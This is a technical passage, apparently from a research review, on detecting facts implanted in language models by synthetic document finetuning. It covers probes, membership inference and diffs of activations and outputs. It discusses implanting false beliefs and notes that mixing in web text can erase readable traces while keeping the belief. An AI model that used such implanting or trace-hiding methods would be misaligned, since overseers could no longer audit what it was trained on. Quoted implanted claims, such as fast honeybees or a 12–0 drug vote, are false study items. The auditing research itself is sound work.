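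Testing only a few facts limits what anyone can conclude about a whole class of them. For three misses out of five, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 23% to 88%. Asking 40 questions about each fact doesn't help much, because the questions share a topic and a set of training documents. The same problem affects the probe's training data, which covered only 59 separate facts.

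Slocum and colleagues call the claims that passed "linearly indiscriminable", which is too strong. When the probe misses a fact, the direction learned from the other 59 facts did not carry over to it, but more facts, another layer or a nonlinear classifier might still separate it. The adversarial test also used only an 8B model, so it can't show how much a far more capable model would represent about the origin of its knowledge.

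### What the probe direction contains

Slocum and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to examine what the adversarial probe was detecting. This tool breaks activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any given token. A person can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

They trained a new probe on all 60 facts, setting its direction to the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. They then took the dot product of this direction with each feature's direction and read through the 20 features with the largest scores, positive or negative. A positive score means the feature pushes a statement towards "true".

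| What activates the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsubstantiated claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail circling the moon | −0.26 |
| Things that are statistically or socially typical | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |

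The features for false claims and for classification labels are to be expected in a truth probe. The hypothetical feature is more interesting because it suggests that the model represents some implanted falsehoods a little like "what if" scenarios. This would fit the egregious claims well, since documents about an inverse cube law of gravity resemble a physics thought experiment whether a person or a model wrote them.

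The "normalness" features are the most relevant to origin. Slocum and colleagues suspect that these features reflect the generated documents' wording, which includes more words of surprise than web text. If so, the probe partly detects how the documents presented the claim.

But the implanted true facts came from the same pipeline, so a lack of normalness would help the probe separate them from the implanted false facts only if the documents about false facts made their claims sound more unusual. This is likely, since a generator has more to explain when it defends a speed of 80 mph for honeybees. The control therefore accounts for synthetic origin but not for other differences between the documents about true facts and those about false ones.

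This analysis can also miss an origin signal. The autoencoder was built for the chat model before SDF, so its features describe distinctions that the model already made. If SDF created a new direction meaning "learned from generated text", the autoencoder would have no feature for it. The direction would appear as a mixture of unrelated features, or in the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Labelling features by reading examples also requires judgment, and the list covers only 20 features.

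### Training can blur the truth direction itself

SDF can narrow the gap between a truth probe's scores for ordinary true and false statements, which makes the probe less useful. Independent experiments measured this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a probe trained on Spanish–English translations. In the 8B model, the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the cake claim and from 0.40 to 0.94 for the claim that arithmetic varies from place to place. Over the same training runs, the gap between plainly true and false statements on unrelated subjects fell from 0.88 to 0.78 in the cake run and to 0.67 in the arithmetic run.

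Training on a dataset of mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, so the blurring is not simply an effect of learning falsehoods. Two control datasets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged. The blurring persisted when the experimenter fitted a new probe after training, so a shift in the truth direction doesn't explain it. The tests are small, with 20 statements in most groups and 40 in the set of plain truths and falsehoods. They gave mixed results on whether a new belief spreads to related claims. Scores for claims that would follow from the cake claim rose by 0.27 on average in the 3B model but hardly changed in the 8B model.

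Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a larger effect in bigger models. They trained truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that some entity exists. Some entities were real, like penicillin, and others were inventions that no training document mentioned, like a drug called tavoxidine. After SDF, the real entities' lead over the invented ones fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points on Qwen3-14B and from 28.6 to 11.1 points on Llama 3.3 70B. On Qwen, this was mostly because the real entities' score fell from 76% to 60%, while the invented ones' score rose only from 45% to 50%.

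If a probe places real and invented drugs only ten points apart, an implanted claim can score close to the true ones without being represented especially like them. An auditor should therefore report the probe's performance on untouched true and false statements in the same trained model alongside its scores for implanted claims. The strict definition of an inverted classification gives some protection against misreading a high score, because it requires the reference to fall below the threshold while the implanted claim rises above it.

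Part of the damage comes from applying SDF to a finished chat model, as Slocum and colleagues did. When Nutter and colleagues trained on the documents before the chat training and added the resulting weight change to the chat model, the gaps were 18.6 and 20.7 points. Probe results from a chat model trained on synthetic documents last may therefore not hold for a model trained on them earlier.

Training can also rotate the truth direction, and then a probe from the original model gives misleading scores on the new one. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the truth directions of an ordinary Llama model and one that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful data. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.58. In the small Llama models that learned false facts, it stayed above 0.8. SDF on a single fact therefore seems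 to rotate the direction less, but fitting a new probe takes little compute and removes any doubt about whether the old one still works.

Some internal tests don't need a probe trained on labelled facts. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely later on. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while Qwen3-8B processed a false claim in its prompt. In the original model, these words came up far more when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. Models trained with SDF showed the same increase for false claims in general, but not for the claim they had been trained on.

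In this case, SDF removed the signs of falsehood for one claim but left the general reaction in place, which is a more specific change than the blurring would suggest. Nobody fitted the lens to implanted facts, so it can't have overfitted to them. But it detects only words about falsehood, so if a model marked a claim as "from generated text" without marking it as false, the lens would miss it.

### The comparison that is still missing

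None of these experiments isolates the effect of a fact's origin. The cleanest test would compare true facts learned from synthetic documents with true facts learned from natural text, the top row of the two-by-two table.

| Test | Statements it separates | What can explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe applied to implanted facts | False synthetic from true natural | Falsehood, or a trace of origin that happens to lie along the truth direction |
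| Adversarial probe with implanted true facts | False from true, with both origins on each side | Falsehood, or differences between documents about false and true facts |
| Adversarial probe without implanted true facts | False synthetic and false natural from true natural | Falsehood, origin or both |
| Origin probe on true facts | True synthetic from true natural | Origin, or something that accompanies it |

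Every statement in the last test is true, so the probe can't separate them by truth, and it shouldn't be able to separate them by conflict with the model's earlier knowledge. A probe that succeeded on held-out facts would have to be using the text's origin or something correlated with it, such as how recently and how often the claim appeared in training.

No published study appears to have run this comparison. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same principle for a different purpose. They compared false claims that a historical figure would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Because all the claims were false, only the figure's attitude toward them varied. An origin test would also hold truth fixed, but would vary the source of the claims instead.

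Slocum and colleagues already had most of the materials for this test. Their 8B model had learned 20 true facts from synthetic documents, and they had 20 ordinary facts for comparison, so someone could relabel the true statements by origin and train a new probe. But with only 40 facts, the probe would have to classify about 26 correctly for the chance of doing that well by guessing to fall below 5%. The test would detect a strong signal but could easily miss a moderate one.

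It would also be better to use true but obscure facts that the original model gets wrong or can't answer. If the model already knew a fact from the web, the synthetic documents would only be a second source for it. The experimenter could randomly assign half of the facts to generated documents and half to documents that people wrote, then mix all the documents into one training run. Testing the probe on the original model is a useful check, because if it separates the two groups before training, it must be detecting their subject matter.

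The most closely related study, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), tried to classify facts as edited or learned in pretraining. It used two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from four methods that change a model's weights directly, without training on documents, and the paper leaves finetuning to future work. For each combination of model, method and dataset, the researchers attempted 1,000 edits and kept those that also worked on a paraphrased question. They then compared last-layer activations for edited and unedited facts.

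Before editing, the two groups were indistinguishable, so their subject matter did not separate them. After editing with ROME, which locates and rewrites the weights that store a fact, a linear method could clearly separate the groups. They were also separable after editing with MEMIT, a related method, but less clearly. They remained linearly inseparable after editing with MEND or MALMEN, which use a second network to compute the weight changes.

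*Has this Fact been Edited?* attributes the separation to unusually high confidence in the edited answers, which is not the same as a record of their origin. One of its two datasets also consists of false edits, so truth and origin are confounded there too. Still, the paper shows that a model can give the same new answer after two kinds of intervention but carry a linear trace of only one. Results from weight editing therefore can't replace a test of SDF, and a result from one SDF recipe may not hold for another.

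## Recency, repetition and likelihood as rival explanations

If someone ran the missing comparison and the probe succeeded, synthetic origin would be only one possible explanation. In a typical SDF run, the model trains on the synthetic documents last, and tens of thousands of them repeat one theme. They are also easy to predict because a language model wrote them. Finetuning a model on 40,000 plainly written articles about the same cake, all by people, would create much the same conditions.

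A probe could therefore be detecting recency, repetition or predictability. The evidence is strongest for recency.

### A model with a known training order

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They collected facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born and what they did, and replaced every name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. They split the people into six sets of roughly 2,600 and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on one set after another, with four question-and-answer pairs per person and five epochs (passes through the data) per set.

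They then asked the model a question in a form that it had never seen in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 13 of 16. For each training stage $k$, they averaged the activations to get a centroid:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{e \in E_k} h(e)$$

$E_k$ is the set of people from stage $k$, and $h(e)$ is the activation for the question about person $e$. The axis is the difference between the first and last centroids, averaged over two training runs and four test questions.

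Along this axis, the six centroids fell in the order of training and close to a straight line. The method guarantees that the first and last centroids are far apart, but it doesn't determine the order of the middle four. Axes built from stages 3 and 5, or from stages 5 and 6, also ordered all six correctly. Only axes built from neighbouring early stages misplaced a few centroids.

Four runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. The direction is also weak, since the plane that best fits the six centroids accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the activations. Early and late people overlap completely when plotted along the two directions in which the activations vary most.

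A linear probe can detect the training stage in which a model learned about a person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to distinguish two stages using 80% of the people from those stages, then tested them on the remaining 20%. Probes did best on stages far apart in training and worst on neighbouring early stages. The table gives the accuracy for the first stage against the last. In the natural-style data, the aliases are phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the wording of the facts varies much more.

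| Condition | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random aliases | Over 90% |
| Natural-style data | About 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | About 85% |
| Random aliases, after 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together | About 63% |
| Natural-style data, after the same mixed training | About 60% |
| All six sets mixed together from the start | 50% |
| Model before any finetuning | 50% |
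| Shuffled probe labels | 50% |

The last three rows are sanity checks that each rule out a different error. If the probe had worked on the model before finetuning, the aliases themselves would have contained information about the training stage. If it had worked on a model whose training was mixed from the start, the six sets would have differed in something other than order.

Shuffling the labels tests the probe and the data split. The experimenter assigns "early" and "late" at random, trains a new probe and tests it on held-out people. A score above chance would mean that information was leaking from the training set to the test set. An auditor testing for origin should shuffle the labels of whole facts and repeat the shuffle many times to see how widely chance results vary. This check can't rule out recency, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both recency and origin.

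The probes scored over 90% even though the text in all six sets was of the same kind and origin. An auditor who compares facts from a recent SDF run with facts from pretraining could get an equally high score from training order alone.

The model can also learn to report this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and finetuned it to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of the finetuning. They don't show that a model uses the information without such finetuning.

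### What moves a fact along the line

"Recency" only approximately describes what this direction measures. When the researchers trained the model on one of the six sets again as a seventh stage, that set's centroid moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't measure when the model first saw a set. The sets that had originally followed the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed.

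The amount of training matters too. Giving one stage 15 epochs instead of five pushed its centroid further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in epochs would reverse the order of two stages, for example if a 30-epoch stage came before a 3-epoch one. This is a problem for studies of SDF, where the implanted claim is usually both the last thing the model learned and one of the most heavily repeated.

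Familiarity also seems to be involved. Aliases the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones, and an axis built only to separate seen from unseen aliases also put the stages in order.

The mixed-training result is the hardest to explain. The model trained for 30 epochs on all six sets in shuffled order, so every set was equally recent by the end. The probe's accuracy was still about 63% and hardly changed after the first few epochs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the distinction persisted through training because it did no harm, but they leave a more exact interpretation open.

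The probes work without exact repetition of text. They did equally well in another version, in which the model saw 20 different examples about each person once instead of four examples five times each. This version is closer to SDF, which uses many different documents about one claim.

The signal depends mainly on the person and only weakly on the individual fact. In one test, every person appeared in both of two training stages but with different questions in each, so the model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes identified the stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely.

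A probe that compares statements on different subjects, such as an implanted fact about concrete and a web fact about France, can separate them by how recently the model was trained on each subject. The adversarial probe is less exposed to this confound because it had to separate two competing answers about the same subject.

### Balancing confidence and activation size

A simpler explanation could be that recent facts produce larger activations or more confident answers. Such differences exist; in the two-stage model, for example, last-token activations had norms about 4.5% larger for late aliases than for early ones. But at another position, where the norms matched, a probe still reached about 70% accuracy.

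To test this more thoroughly, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the two stages on many statistics at once:

1. For each test question, they computed six statistics of the activation: its length, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. (Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are.)
2. They divided each statistic's range into $N$ bins, which gives $N^6$ possible cells. One cell might hold the questions with long activations, a high mean, low skewness and so on.
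3. They discarded examples until every cell held equal numbers from the early and late stages.
4. They trained one probe on the balanced data and another on a random subset of the same size, then tested both on the same held-out people.

The random subset controls for the loss of data, since a probe trained on less data usually does worse. If the balanced probe fell to 50% and the probe trained on the random subset did not, the six statistics would explain the signal. Balancing all six together also removes differences in their combinations, such as activations that are both long and heavy-tailed, which balancing one at a time would miss. Choosing $N$ involves a trade-off, since narrower bins match the stages more closely but leave less data.

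The balanced probe did noticeably worse than the random one at only two of the last ten token positions, and it stayed far above chance at most of the ten. Balancing on seven statistics of the model's output, including the highest score it gave any next token and the entropy (uncertainty) of its prediction, gave a similar result. The researchers also generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced on how uncertain and varied these were. This reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so confidence probably contributes a little but can't explain most of the signal.

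An auditor can use the same procedure with the labels "synthetic" and "natural". This is worth doing because *Has this Fact been Edited?* traced the separation between edited and unedited facts to unusually confident answers. But balancing removes only the differences the auditor thought to measure, and no simple statistic is known to capture recency.

### Controlling recency and repetition during training

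Recency is easier to remove before training than after. The single mixed run already proposed for the missing comparison controls for it, since training-order probes fell to exactly chance when the data was mixed from the start. Adding the natural documents later is not enough, since the old order was still detectable after 30 epochs of mixed training.

The ordinary web pages in Slocum and colleagues' training mixture do not provide this control. The model trains on them at the same time as the synthetic documents, but it had learned that Paris is the capital of France long before then.

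If the two kinds of document can't be mixed, the experimenter can train two models, one on the synthetic documents first and the other on the natural documents first. A direction that tracks recency should label the synthetic facts "late" in one model and "early" in the other. If a probe fitted to the first model correctly labels facts by origin in the second, order alone can't explain its success.

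To rule out repetition, the experimenter has to match the number of documents per fact and the number of epochs. Matching 40,000 synthetic documents about an obscure fact is impractical because there aren't that many natural web pages about it. Cutting the synthetic side to a few hundred documents per fact is more realistic, but the model may then fail to learn some facts. The experimenter should also check that the model answers questions about both groups equally well, because a difference in how well it learned them could be mistaken for a difference in origin.

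The documents' theme can itself affect activations, even if the counts match. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that narrow finetuning creates strong biases in activations that reveal the subject of the training data. The control for this is a natural corpus that is just as narrow. If the synthetic documents cover 20 facts about cooking and concrete, the natural ones should cover 20 facts of the same kinds.

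### Likelihood and the basic membership score

Synthetic text also differs from natural text in how well a model can predict it. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the average loss is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so predictable text has a low loss.

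Membership inference uses this number to test whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so the basic score is $-\ell(x)$, and the tester flags a text as a member of the training set if its score exceeds some threshold. Several variants try to correct for the fact that some texts are easy for any model:

- The reference score subtracts the loss of a second, comparable model.
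- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program.
- Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%, because a text the model has seen should contain fewer big surprises.
- Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's score for how the model spread its probabilities over all possible next tokens.

A language model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. Its output therefore has a low loss under that model, and usually under other language models too, even if none of them trained on it.

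In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured how badly synthetic text misleads membership tests. They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, whose training data are public, on passages from its training set and similar passages from outside it (non-members). They then replaced the non-members with synthetic passages, made by giving a language model the first 30 tokens of each human non-member and letting it continue for up to 200 tokens.

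The table gives the AUC for separating real members from non-members. The first four columns of results are for Wikipedia passages.

| Writer of the non-members | Loss | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib | Loss, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
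| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The loss score's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.20 when the unseen passages came from Llama 3.1 8B. By this score, a synthetic passage that GPT-Neo had never seen looked more like training data than a passage it had trained on 80% of the time. On Wikipedia, the loss and Min-K%++ scores had this problem with every generator.

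Naseh and Mireshghallah conclude that these tests flag synthetic text as training data whatever its source. This is mostly right for scores based directly on likelihood, but on scientific papers the loss score stayed above 0.5 for text from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the reference score often did too.

They also describe the zlib score as more robust, which seems too generous. Its AUC on Wikipedia is 0.62 with human non-members and 0.96 with text from Llama 2. Membership is the same in both tests, so the increase must come from differences between the human and machine passages, perhaps in length or compressibility. The zlib score is probably also detecting machine text, but with the sign reversed.

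### Why one statistic serves both tasks

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that the overlap is not a defect of particular scores. Under idealised conditions, membership inference and machine-text detection have the same best statistic:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

Here $P_M(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text, and $P_Q(x)$ is its probability in human writing.

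The detection half of the proof assumes that text comes from $P_Q$ if a person wrote it and from $P_M$ if the model did. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the test that catches the most machine text at a given false-alarm rate uses $\Lambda$, which compares the text's probabilities under $P_Q$ and $P_M$.

For membership, the two hypotheses are that the training set consists of $N$ texts drawn from human writing, or that it consists of $N-1$ such texts plus $x$. Koike and colleagues assume a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly, so $P_M(x)$ equals the share of the training set made up of copies of $x$. Once the number of copies is known, the rest of the model gives no further evidence about whether someone added $x$.

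Write $q$ for $P_Q(x)$ and $k$ for the number of copies. If nobody added $x$, all $k$ copies got in by chance. If somebody did, one copy is certain and only $k-1$ got in by chance. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}} = \frac{k}{Nq} = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

where the last step uses $P_M(x) = k/N$. For example, if a text makes up one in a million human texts and the training set has a million texts, one copy is expected by chance. If the model's probability implies three copies, the ratio is 3.

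A high value of $\Lambda$ means that the model assigns a text a higher probability than expected for human writing. The model may have been trained on the text, or a model may have written it, and $\Lambda$ alone can't distinguish these cases.

No real model meets the assumptions. Koike and colleagues note that language models usually see their data only once, so other statistics may detect membership better in practice. They also stress that a shared optimum doesn't guarantee that actual methods perform similarly on both tasks.

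They tested this on 15 methods from the two fields. For membership they used five Pythia models, which are open models with known training data, and for detection they used text from three open generators. The rank correlation between the methods' performance on the two tasks was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.78 among the ten methods that did best on membership. Binoculars, a machine-text detector that compares a text's loss with the loss expected from two related models, came first on both tasks.

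These are correlations between rankings, and the membership scores themselves were poor. On Wikipedia, the AUC of the plain loss score ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.57 for the largest. Scale partly explains this, as *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) shows that loss-based membership inference gets harder as the training set grows relative to the model. In the same data, machine origin can easily affect a likelihood score more than membership does.

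Holding origin fixed separates the two. An early example is *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, in which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect membership from activations. They collected texts the model had not seen, finetuned it on a random half and trained the probe to separate the two halves. In one version, ChatGPT wrote all the texts, so the probe couldn't separate the halves by machine style.

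### Auditing a collection of synthetic documents

Niu, Ge and Huang applied the same control to synthetic finetuning data in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026). They finetuned Pythia-2.8B for ten epochs on 10,000 documents from Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-written educational text, and withheld other Cosmopedia documents as non-members. Both groups are synthetic, so a test that only detects machine writing would score at chance.

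For each document, the framework computes several likelihood statistics, some of which compare the finetuned model with the original one. A logistic regression, fitted to a small set of documents with known membership, combines them into one score $T$. The auditor then compares document $d_i$ with $n$ known non-members to get a p-value:

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{non-members with a score of at least } T(d_i)\}}{n+1}$$

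If only nine of 999 non-members score as high as the document, its p-value is 0.01.

The combined score reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best simpler method, which divides the finetuned model's loss by the original model's. The combined score identified 15% of members at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of non-members, and 39% at a threshold that falsely flags 5%.

Niu and colleagues applied these scores to collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents. To test whether a collection contained training data, they measured the distance between its score distribution and that of known non-members. They then repeatedly shuffled documents between the two groups to see how often chance alone produced a distance that large. To identify individual members, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents to 10%.

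The first test flagged 96.7% to 100% of collections when half of their documents were members, but only 9% to 26% when 10% were. The second test always identified less than a third of the members, even in collections made up entirely of members.

A rough calculation shows why the two results differ so much. In a collection of 100 documents, 50 of them members, about 39% of the members and 5% of the non-members should score above the 5% threshold, which is roughly 22 documents in total. A collection without members should have about five, and it would almost never reach 22 by chance.

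To name individual documents, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\times 0.10$$

where $m$ is the number of documents. With $m = 100$, it can use a cutoff of 0.05 only if at least 50 documents fall below it, and there are only about 22. A cutoff of 0.01 requires ten documents, but the expected number is about eight. The procedure must therefore use an even stricter cutoff, which most members don't pass. Many documents with weak evidence are enough to show that something was in the training data, but not to show which documents were.

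Exposure probably affects how strong the evidence is. On scientific papers from the pretraining data of Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was 0.76, and the procedure identified only 11% to 13% of members even when every document in the collection was a member. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated passes during finetuning leave a stronger signal. But a Llama model reached an AUC of 0.97 on medical questions and answers after only two epochs, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation.

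These tests depend on suitable non-members for comparison. In the medical experiment, including more long answers than usual in the comparison set pushed the share of false positives above 10% in some collections. Human-written non-members would be a much worse choice for auditing synthetic documents. Given Naseh and Mireshghallah's results, a likelihood-based test could flag the whole collection even if the model had never trained on any of it. The right comparison is unused documents from the same generator and pipeline.

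A successful audit of this kind shows that the model trained on particular synthetic documents. It doesn't show a learned origin signal, because the documents are in the prompt and natural text plays no part in the comparison. An auditor who wants to know whether training affects the two kinds of text differently needs unused natural documents as well. For each document, the auditor can measure how much training reduced the loss:

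$$g(x) = \ell_{\text{before}}(x) - \ell_{\text{after}}(x)$$

Subtracting the average $g$ of unused synthetic documents from that of the trained ones separates the effect of training on those particular texts from the effect of their general style. The same subtraction for natural documents provides a comparison. Even then, synthetic text usually starts with a lower loss and so has less room to improve, which could produce a difference between the two results unrelated to how the model stores what it learned. The auditor should therefore compare only synthetic and natural documents that had about the same loss before training.

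## Comparing a model's activations before and after training

In the tests so far, the auditor has to choose a statement or document to test. An auditor who also has the model from before the synthetic training can begin without knowing what the training was about. Narrow finetuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and Minder and colleagues showed how to turn that shift into words. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

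1. Run the original model and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record both models' activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average difference into words.
5. Steer the finetuned model by adding a scaled-up copy of the difference to its activations while it answers unrelated questions.

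For position $j$ and $N$ samples $x_i$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{orig}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{orig}}_j$ are the two models' activations. Changes that depend on the particular text mostly cancel in the average, which leaves a shift that is present whatever the model is reading.

Two tools translate the activation difference into tokens. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the difference to score every token in the vocabulary. A Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". It then replaces the activation at the final question mark with the difference and records which token the model predicts next.

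For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, the top Patchscope tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a document about baking cakes.

### How much an investigator can infer

Minder and colleagues tested 33 finetuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact through SDF. Six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misaligned more broadly. Another six had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

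At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic. Picking the best position inflates this figure, but activations from either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens even when the best position was picked the same way.

The researchers then gave an automated investigator based on GPT-5 the tokens and some steered answers, but no hint about the training topic. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second investigator had only ordinary answers and chat access. Another language model graded both investigators' conclusions from 1 to 5. For the SDF models, a 2 required identifying the right topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

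| Evidence available | Prompts allowed | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences usually revealed the topic but revealed the details much less often. The gap between investigators also varied by type of model. Chat alone worked very well on the word-game models, whose replies show what they were trained to do.

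Later work changes the translation step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds a Jacobian lens, which, unlike the logit lens, doesn't depend on a direction having the same meaning in a middle layer as in the last one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that puts the differences into sentences. The method named the secret word for most of the word-game models but did worse than Minder and colleagues' method on misaligned models, possibly because its descriptions emphasised the format of the training data over the subject. That may be less of a drawback for an auditor looking for synthetic text, since a document's format can be a clue to how it was produced.

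### Why the shift appears, and what weakens it

If all 40,000 training documents are about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three small models. They replaced the part of each finetuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss on the synthetic documents rose in all three, so the shift helps the models predict them. On web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. For Gemma, it rose slightly, but about as much as when the researchers replaced the activations along unrelated directions.

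If this explanation is right, mixing in unrelated text should weaken the shift, because a constant push towards baking words makes predictions worse on other pages. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 pages from C4. Even 4,000 pages weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000 pages, no investigator averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 pages reduced the trace to the baseline, but it also made the model adopt the false facts less strongly. This trade-off was much milder in the other two models.

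Slocum and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-1.7B with six implanted facts, averaging layer-15 differences over 2,000 samples of web text. Training on fewer synthetic documents weakened the trace, but the model also adopted the claims less fully. Adding web text to 8,000 synthetic documents instead weakened the trace while preserving the belief. This takes more computation because the model also has to train on the added text.

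The two studies share several researchers and use closely related training pipelines, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. Still, they suggest that a model can keep an implanted claim while losing most of the readable shift, so the shift is not simply how the model stores the claim.

Mixing also shrinks the trace less for some kinds of finetuning. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary chats to the harmful-advice data, the trace shrank, but an investigator with the activation differences still did better than one with 50 chat prompts.

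### Recovering training content from output probabilities

An auditor may be able to do without activations altogether. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, describe a method called Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which needs only the two models' probabilities for the next token. They let the finetuned model continue raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation, from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "It". At each step, they score every candidate token $x_t$ by

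$$s(x_t) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t) - \beta\log p_{\text{orig}}(x_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far and $\beta$ sets how strongly to amplify the difference between the models. They usually set $\beta = 1$, which makes a token's weight $p_{\text{ft}}^2/p_{\text{orig}}$.

Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.3, but training has raised the probability of "cake" from 0.01 to 0.1. The finetuned model alone would produce "the" three times as often as "cake". The combined scores are 0.3 for "the" and 1 for "cake", which favours "cake" by more than three to one. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens to which the finetuned model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token.

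The researchers generated 50 texts from each of the 20 SDF models that Minder and colleagues had used. One language model summarised the texts and another graded the summary. Grading was stricter than in the earlier study, since a score of 4 required two to four exact names, numbers or mechanisms. Contrastive decoding averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models, whereas the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 across all 20. For one model, the generated texts named a drug and included the false 12–0 committee vote in its favour and the claimed 37% reduction in patients' decline.

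The comparison with the original model contributes more for the larger finetuned model. Setting $\beta = 0$, which ignores the original model, lowered the average grade from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3-32B. For the small model, sampling freely without the conversational format already recovers a good deal. The method needs the full set of output probabilities, so it does not work on services that reveal only the few most likely tokens.

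*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also compares outputs, but on fixed web text. At each position, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most after finetuning, then counts which tokens appear most often across the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with two web pages for every training document. A trace that is no longer readable in averaged activations may therefore still be readable in the outputs.

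### Narrow training or synthetic origin?

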